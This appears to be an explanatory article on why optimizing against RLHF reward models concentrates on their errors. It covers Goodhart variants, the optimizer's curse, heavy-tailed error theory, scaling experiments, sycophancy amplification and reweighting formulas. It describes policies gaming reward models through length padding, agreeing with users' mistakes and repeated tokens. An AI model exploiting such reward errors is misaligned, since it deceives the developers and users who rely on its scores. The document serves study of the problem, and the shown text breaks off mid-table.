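# Why optimization concentrates on reward-model errors instead of sampling them at random

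## What reward models are and what the claim says

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use one when no formula captures the quality they want, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary, and people have time to judge only a small share of the outputs. They collect some human judgements, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly or filter its outputs by score. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

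Every reward model makes mistakes, and even one that is accurate on average can give bad results when it is used to search for high-scoring outputs. An output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the search finds both kinds. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes and on how strongly the search selects for high scores.

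### Training from comparisons

Annotators find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard recipe. An annotator sees a prompt and two outputs, a and b, and picks the better one. The developer assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the annotator's choice depends, with some randomness, on the difference between the two scores. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

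P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change any probability, and the scale has no natural zero.

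In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied this recipe to summaries of Reddit posts and released almost 65,000 human comparisons. They also tested their reward models on news summaries, a kind of text the models had not trained on. On these summaries, the model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the human labelers on 66.5% of pairs, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Developers mostly judge reward models by this kind of accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept out of training) that the model ranks as people do.

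### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which needs no further training. The developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The base policy is the language model's distribution over outputs before any optimization against the reward model.

The other common method is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. Writing π for the policy in training, π₀ for the base policy and U(y) for the score of output y, the objective is to choose π so as to maximize

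E[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as π puts more probability on outputs that are rare under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Some researchers instead maximize the expected score subject to a cap on the KL divergence.

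Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Raising n, lowering β or training for longer all increase the optimization pressure, which is how strongly the procedure favours high scores. Neither method contains a term for how good the outputs really are, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction.

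### Proxy reward, true value and error

Three quantities run through everything that follows. The proxy reward, U, is the score that the reward model gives an output. The true value, V, is how good the output is by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. The error is the difference:

X = U − V

A positive X means that the reward model overrates the output. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the other order, so signs differ between papers.)

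Nobody observes V directly, so experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They could then measure both U and V for any output. However, V in such a study is itself a model's score, so any gap between the gold model and what people want goes undetected.

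How the error X varies across outputs matters more than its size. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount is harmless for selection, because it ranks outputs exactly as the true value does. The error does damage only when the model overrates some outputs more than others, which can happen in two ways.

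An error is random if, given an output's true value, it does not depend on anything else about the output. A kitchen scale whose reading wobbles by a few grams makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the output, as when a market scale reads heavy whenever the goods sit near its left edge. A seller who repeats whatever earned more last time will end up using the left edge, even without understanding the scale. A policy in training can drift in the same way toward any property that the reward model overrates.

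"Random" here describes how errors are distributed across different outputs, since a trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Best-of-n selection still favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance, but finding one such output doesn't help in writing another.

Length is the standard example of a systematic error. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Padding a summary was therefore one way to raise its score without improving it.

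### The claim

The claim has two parts. The first is that optimization changes which errors occur, so the average error on held-out data does not predict the error after optimization.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in a thousand of the base policy's outputs is an exploit, meaning an output that the reward model greatly overrates. The reward model overrates each exploit by 10 points, enough to rank it above every other kind of output, and scores all other outputs correctly. Its average error on the base policy's outputs is then 0.01 points. Only about one random pair in 500 contains an exploit, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws 1,000 outputs and selects the one with the highest score. There is a 63% chance that the draws include at least one exploit, in which case an exploit is selected. With the same reward model,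 the average error of the selected output is therefore 6.3 points, more than 600 times the average error without selection.

Real reward models are more complicated, but the same pattern has appeared in practice. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below the predicted ones, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's score likewise rose at first and then fell as optimization increased.

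The same problem arises without language models in management science, where researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to choose a better policy, and then use a model again to estimate how much the new policy would gain. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still reported employment gains of about 60%. They also showed that reported gains can be spurious when the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, and even when the models that choose and evaluate the policy are fitted to separate halves of the data. Statistical models that guard against overfitting pull their estimates toward zero where data are thin. That bias is small on the historical data but can be large on the cases that a new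 policy creates. The simulation proves that false gains can occur but does not measure how often they do. The team from one of the original refugee studies has since responded with estimates of real gains that do not depend on a predictive model.

"Does not predict" is too strong if taken literally. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, and compared accuracy with the results of optimization. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so accuracy is informative, but less so under the more aggressive method. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Randomly flipped labels are also only one way for reward models to differ, and a simple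 one, so the correlation could well be weaker in practice.

The choice of test data may be one cause. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues tried testing on outputs from the model to be optimized, but this did not consistently help. Their result fits the invented case above, where the held-out pairs came from the policy to be optimized and still contained almost no exploits.

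The second part of the claim, that caution calibrated to average uncertainty can be too weak, follows from the first. Suppose the developer in the invented case measures the reward model's errors on ordinary outputs and finds a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If the developer deducts twice that from every score as a precaution, the ranking stays the same because every output loses the same amount, and the exploit is still overrated by more than 9 points. A deduction protects only if it is much larger for the exploit than for other outputs, so the developer needs an uncertainty estimate that is much higher for the exploit. Disagreement among several reward models is a popular estimate, but Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

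### From Goodhart's law to four kinds of failure

The idea predates reward models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a regulator requires banks to hold 3% of capital in reserve under an exact definition, accountants will find ways to satisfy the definition, and the figure will be a worse measure of whether the banks are sound.

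Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the AI version of the claim. The term combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the statistical result that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, a powerful agent that optimizes a proxy U for some true value V will in effect seek out places where U overestimates V. This happens even if the agent has no ill will, because upward errors are unusually likely where U is very high.

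The same entry anticipates the point about caution. If an AI avoids options whose value it is unsure of, a wide enough search will still tend to land on options where it has underestimated its uncertainty, or where it knows its formal target precisely but that target differs from what people value. Arbital also acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and it describes a case where the curse does little harm. If U and V are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V, even though V will fall short of U.

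That counterexample came from Scott Garrabrant, who had noticed that people were using "Goodhart's law" for several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- *Regressional:* choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the winner is predictably worse than its score.
- *Extremal:* strong selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limits.
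- *Causal:* someone raises the proxy by a route that leaves the goal untouched, like a teacher who alters the test scores.
- *Adversarial:* another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Random error alone can cause regressional Goodhart effects. The extremal and causal kinds usually involve systematic error, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both. In the extremal case, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In the causal case, informative answers may tend to be long, so a policy can add length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected the extremal kind to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores, and thought their models,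 all of the GPT-3 generation, were too weak for the adversarial kind. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate each mechanism.

The assumption of random error can still fit experimental results, however. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They derived it from a simple setup in which the optimizer picks from independent draws from a bell curve, using only noisy comparisons. The outputs in this setup have no length, style or other shared property for a policy to learn.

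## What independent-noise models predict and how they were tested

The bell-curve setup behind that square-root formula belongs to a family of models that treat reward-model error as noise added to the true value. These models usually also assume that the error is independent of the true value, so errors are typically the same size for good outputs as for bad ones. With that assumption, one can calculate how much of a high score is error and whether harder selection still improves the outputs, then compare the results with experiments.

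### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a manager who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the manager repeated the analysis many times. The chosen option still tends to be worth less than its estimate, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

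The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Writing U for estimates and V for true values,

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because a has the highest estimate. Since b does not depend on the estimates, the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left, the manager's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

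If three options all have a true value of zero and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve, the winning estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options the figure is 1.54. This disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then wins more often on merit. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation. In the corrected results, disappointment falls much more slowly as the options move apart. Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. If two equally good options are each as likely to get a high estimate as a low one, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time when the errors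 are independent. When the errors always move together, it is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero.

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the manager first specifies a prior, which is a distribution of plausible true values, and how noisy the estimates are. The manager then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's average true value given the estimates, and ranks the options by that figure. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls high estimates down toward the prior. It works because each corrected figure is right on average given everything the manager has seen, so choosing the highest one adds no bias. Ben-Haim raises the practical difficulty of obtaining these distributions. A developer could estimate them from ordinary outputs, but those supply little data about the extreme scores on which selection depends.

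Shrinkage also may not change the decision. If all options share one prior and all estimates are equally noisy, every estimate shrinks by the same rule, so the same option wins and only its forecast becomes more accurate. The winner changes only when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes have labels that can be off by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest label reads 60. A tenth box has an exact label of 50. The nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the tenth was the right choice. Best-of-n selection uses a single score for each option, which doesn't show which estimates are noisier.

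### Bell-curve value and error

For reward models, the simplest version of the noise model lets V and X be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σX. The proxy reward is U = V + X. To find the average true value at a given score, look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σV², since the independent error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of U is σV² + σX². The two cancel when k = σV²/(σV² + σX²). For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder V − kU averages zero at every score. Therefore

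E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

True value is a fixed share of the score, however high the score is. Gao and colleagues prove the same identity in an appendix and show that it also holds approximately when the error has a different distribution but is very small.

Suppose the error varies as much as the true value does, with σV = σX = 1. The share is then one half, and U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-10 has a proxy reward of 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

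| n | Proxy reward of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if the scorer made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, so a developer who trusted the scores would expect twice the actual improvement. Selecting with the noisy scorer still achieves about 71% of the gain from a perfect one. Even with much larger errors (σX = 3), when only a tenth of the winning score is true value on average, best-of-1,000 raises the average true value by about 1.0.

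This is the noise model at its strongest, and it contradicts part of the claim under discussion. The average error on ordinary outputs is zero and does not predict the error after selection, but the spread of those errors and the spread of the true values together predict it exactly. A developer could measure both spreads on a sample from the base policy and forecast the result of best-of-60,000.

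### A floor that needs only independence

Independence guarantees something even without bell curves. Suppose a developer accepts every output that scores at least t. An output of true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, which happens with probability

w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v)

An output with a higher true value needs less upward error to be accepted, so the weight w(v) never falls as v rises. Selection multiplies the base policy's distribution of true values by this weight, and the average true value of the accepted outputs exceeds the base average by Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)]. This covariance cannot be negative. For any two outputs with true values v and v′, the better output never has the smaller weight, so the product (v − v′)(w(v) − w(v′)) is zero or positive, and the average of this product over random pairs is twice the covariance.

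The argument also applies to best-of-n, where a higher true value never lowers an output's chance of being selected, and to the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, which reweights outputs by an exponential function of their score. Independent error can eliminate the benefit of selection, but it cannot make the outputs worse on average than the base policy's. It therefore cannot explain training runs that end below their starting quality.

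True quality can still fall temporarily as the number of samples grows. Suppose the invented exploit from the previous section, which the reward model overrates by 10 points, appears in one output in a thousand regardless of true value, and true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 samples rarely include an exploit, and the chosen output has an average true value of 2.3. With best-of-3,000, the chosen output is nearly always an exploit, usually picked from only a handful, and the average true value drops to 0.9. With a million samples, the chosen output is the best of about a thousand exploits, and the average recovers to 3.2. Few developers draw a million samples per prompt, so in practice they might see quality rise and then fall, but not recover.

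### Light and heavy tails

The effect of unlimited optimization pressure depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked this out for two kinds of optimization in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, which means that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

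In the first case, a developer keeps only outputs with U ≥ t, where U is the sum of the true value V and the error X, and raises t. If V and X follow bell curves, each further point of either is harder to reach than the last, so a very high U most likely comes from moderately large values of both. If they have heavy tails, each further point is easier to reach than the last, so a very high U most likely comes from one enormous value. When the error has the heavier tail, that enormous value is almost always the error, and the true value looks like a random draw from the base policy.

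Kwa and colleagues prove that, for independent V and X, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a bell curve, and V has no upper limit. If X instead satisfies a slightly stricter definition of heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is lighter by somewhat more than a factor of t, the average returns to its level before optimization. They call this second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". By the argument about the floor, independent error cannot push the average below that level.

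The other kind of optimization is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the error is independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty toward zero again makes the average true value of the best policy grow without limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty fails because a policy can greatly raise its average score by producing extreme outputs very rarely. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the base policy produces errors above 10,000 once in 10¹² outputs. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. With a bell-curve error of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2 points. With the heavy-tailed error, a policy that produces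 errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gets the same 10-point gain for only about 0.0003 nats. The policy's average true value does not change, because its ordinary outputs stay the same.

This result holds even if V and X are not independent, but it only proves that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is large, a policy in such a setup can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, and the quality of those answers can fall to keep the divergence at the target. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but creates a new error wherever the true value itself has extreme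 values, as trading profits do.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection up to n = 65,536, drawing true values and errors independently from various distributions. In most runs the true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the scorer was good by ordinary standards. With bell-curve errors, true value rose throughout. With moderately heavy tails, it rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall at around n = 100 or 1,000. With the most extreme distribution, the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never raised true value much.

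### Testing the tails, and the doubt about independence

Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used the scores because they could not observe the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy tail in the error would show up in the score unless a heavy tail in the true value cancelled it.

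Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat were close to a bell curve, as were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one.

Samples of this size contain little information about one-in-a-million outputs, so the team also searched for extremes directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, adapted from a technique for attacking chatbots' safety training, to search for the strings that Starling scored highest. The best string scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about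 13 nats, the same as best-of-n with n around 1.7 million, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

That is good evidence against one route to catastrophe but weaker evidence against exploits in general. The search optimized for high scores and produced gibberish, whereas a fluent exploit with a slightly lower score would require far less KL divergence. Light-tailed errors can also do damage at realistic levels of selection. The invented exploit's error is bounded, which is as light-tailed as an error can be, but true value still fell by more than half between best-of-100 and best-of-3,000.

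The team also deliberately created a heavy-tailed error. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. This proxy was a reward model's score, treated as the true value, plus an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed one billion while the text filled up with "the". Clipping the reward would have prevented this. The error was also systematic, because it depended on a property the model could learn to produce, so the run does not separate the effect of the heavy tail from the effect of learning.

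Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every true value, but not independent. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a noisy score, and all others get an exact one. When the threshold is high, nearly everything that passes is a noisy output, so the average true value approaches a limit instead of growing indefinitely. The paper gives this limit as zero, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the noisy outputs pass most easily. If the noisy band runs from −2 to −1 instead, the limit is −1, which is worse than the base policy. Optimization can therefore do worse than the base policy merely because scores are noisier for bad outputs than for good ones.

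A reader of an earlier version of the argument, posted on a forum, objected more broadly that a proxy usually tracks the true value in the domain where people chose it but may have no relation to it elsewhere. An expert can ordinarily judge the quality of a research proposal, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's rating reflects the manipulation, and that error is nothing like independent noise. Another reader thought dependence was a much likelier cause of catastrophe than heavy tails. A coauthor, answering a different comment, called extremal Goodhart more important overall. Earlier work had already formalized it, however, and the team found it more interesting to show that bad outcomes are possible even when the error is independent. The objection is sound for reward models. One can always write U = V + X, but nothing in how people train reward models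 makes V and X independent.

### The 2022 scaling experiments

The most informative test of the independent-noise models came before these theorems, in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred, and held out a tenth of the pairs. The labels therefore contained none of the random mistakes that human annotators make, so the proxies' errors came from other sources, such as their limited size and data.

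The team measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and fitted a curve to the average gold score for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how soon the curve bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running n = 60,000, where it still fit. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

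Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods, while the proxy scores kept climbing. Scores on single prompts were much less orderly than these averages. In the best-of-n runs, one prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 gave "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), best-of-100 gave a sentence about tornadoes (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 gave a definition of a pothole (0.55). The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

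Independent bell-curve error cannot produce the fall in gold score. Under that model, true value is a fixed, positive share of the proxy score, so the gold score would rise in a straight line with the proxy score, which itself rises with n. Gao and colleagues also concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They interpreted α as reflecting ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and β as reflecting the proxy's failure on unfamiliar outputs.

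The fall in true value alone does not rule out independent error, because heavy-tailed or lumpy independent errors can also produce a rise and then a fall. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models and take their theorems to mean that light-tailed independent error prevents such a decline. They therefore think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true value, though they note that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's 2022 models may have had them. Their theorems don't fully justify this inference, because they describe unlimited optimization pressure and the decline occurred at finite pressure. Dependence is still the most plausible explanation, because the fitted best-of-n curve, when extended, drops below the base level, which independent error cannot cause.

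Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same while β fell as proxies grew. More data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons, but proxies with fewer were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing.

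The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The team compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The team suggests this may be because this kind of training only reweights what the base policy already produces, so a larger policy begins with a better model of human-written answers but applies no more optimization pressure. That would be consistent with the damage depending on the reward model's errors and the amount of selection. The team tested only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, which is too few to tell whether this holds for much stronger models.

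Stronger KL penalties stopped the policy earlier, but at any given KL divergence the penalty left the gold score unchanged and raised the proxy score. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n. Lambert puts the difference at roughly ten times in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture for a course on RLHF. When the team compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

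### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has been found well beyond the original setup. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL divergence for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem remains because the policy still learns an implicit reward model from the same limited data. The survey also cites a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. The proof must rest on assumptions that exclude independent bell-curve error, because best-of-n with that kind of error keeps improving indefinitely.

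The exact shape of the curve is less settled. Aouad and colleagues' square-root formula levels off when the data run out, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula turns down. The square-root formula fitted better than the alternatives Aouad and colleagues tried, and it held across proxy sizes, noise levels and two optimization methods. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Aouad and colleagues derived their formula as an upper bound. A carefully constructed procedure can reach that bound, but others can do worse. Their smallest proxy, with 600 million parameters, was also 200 times the size of Gao and colleagues' smallest, and the curve turns down later and more gently for larger proxies. Independent noise may therefore approximate the errors of a good reward model fairly well under moderate optimization, but those of a weak one poorly under heavy optimization.

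Both studies used a model to judge true value, and Lambert notes that real systems diverge somewhat differently from simulated ones. Anthropic researchers measured the effect without a gold model. They split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of them, and scored the results with both. A gap between the two scores indicates error specific to the comparisons in one half. If both reward models overrate the same outputs, the two scores rise together and the test does not detect the error.

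## How optimization shifts probability toward overrated outputs

Best-of-n and KL-penalized reinforcement learning both move probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones. For each method, a formula gives the change in each output's probability. We can use these formulas to work out which errors become common, how quickly, and when they start to do more harm than the optimization does good. The calculation doesn't assume that error is independent of true value.

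### The reweighting formula

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of the output's score:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ), where λ = 1/β

The constant Z(λ) is the average of exp(λU) over the base policy's outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. λ measures the optimization pressure because it is zero for the base policy and rises as the penalty weakens.

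The proof is short, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula gives, for any policy π,

log(π/π₀) = log(π/π_λ) + λU − log Z(λ)

Averaging this over the outputs of π and substituting it into the objective leaves

β · log Z(λ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π_λ.

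If one output scores a point higher than another, optimization raises its probability relative to the other's by a factor of e^λ. At λ = 1, this factor is about 2.7 for a lead of one point and about 3,000 for a lead of eight. The factor is the same whether the extra points come from true value V or error X, because the score is U = V + X and so exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λX). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also splits the reward into a true and a spurious part. For the group of outputs with true value v, optimization multiplies total probability by a factor proportional to exp(λv) times the group's average of exp(λX). If error is independent of true value, this average is the same for every group and doesn't affect their relative probabilities. But if a few bad outputs have very large errors, the average for their group can be high enough to outweigh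 its lower exp(λv).

### How error and true value respond to pressure

For any measurable property f of an output, the average of f under π_λ is E₀[f · exp(λU)] / Z(λ), where E₀ is the average under the base policy. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives E_λ[fU] − E_λ[f] · E_λ[U], which is the covariance of f with the score. As λ rises, therefore,

- the average score changes at the rate Var(U);
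- the average error changes at the rate Cov(X, U);
- the average true value changes at the rate Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X).

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives the same rules for a closely related reweighting, of situations instead of outputs.

A variance cannot be negative, so the average score never falls. Average true value falls only if Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). In a straight-line fit of error against true value, each point of true value lost then comes with more than one extra point of error. A weaker negative relation slows the improvement without reversing it. If V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent after reweighting, because the weight is the product of a factor that depends only on V and a factor that depends only on X. Average true value then does not fall at any λ.

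The variances and covariances in these rules are computed under the reweighted policy, so they change as λ rises. A relation between error and value that is too rare to notice in the base policy's outputs can dominate at higher λ. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the rule to find the best stopping point for a softened best-of-n, which picks one of n outputs at random with probability proportional to exp(λU). True value peaks where its covariance with the score reaches zero.

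A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues covers a broad class of selection methods and allows four shapes for the curve of true value: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. These shapes have at most one turning point, so the list omits the curve in the previous section, where independent exploits made true value rise, fall and then recover as n grew.

The same rule covers the share of any kind of output. Let f equal 1 for outputs of kind c and 0 for the rest, and write p(c) for their share. Then log p(c) changes at the rate

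E_λ[U | c] − E_λ[U]

A kind of output becomes more common whenever its average score is above the current overall average, even if good outputs score higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this rule on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. They had measured the score gap on answers from a different base model than the one used for best-of-n, so the two results came from separate samples. Average scores determine the direction of the change only under weak optimization pressure.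 Shapira and colleagues also show that under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse it.

### One exploit in 10,000 outputs

An invented example shows how sudden the change can be. Ordinary outputs have independent, normally distributed true values (variance 0.75) and errors (variance 0.25), both averaging zero, so their scores have a standard deviation of 1. One output in 10,000 is an exploit with a true value of −3 and an error of 11, which give it a score of 8. The exploits raise the mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, only from 0.25 to 0.26. A developer who checked 1,000 outputs from the base policy would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploits.

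Under reweighting, ordinary outputs have an average score of λ, of which 0.75λ is true value. The exploits' base probability of 0.0001 grows by a factor of exp(8λ) before division by Z(λ). The results are as follows:

| λ | Share of exploits | Average score | Average error | Average true value | True value expected from a fitted bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
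| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
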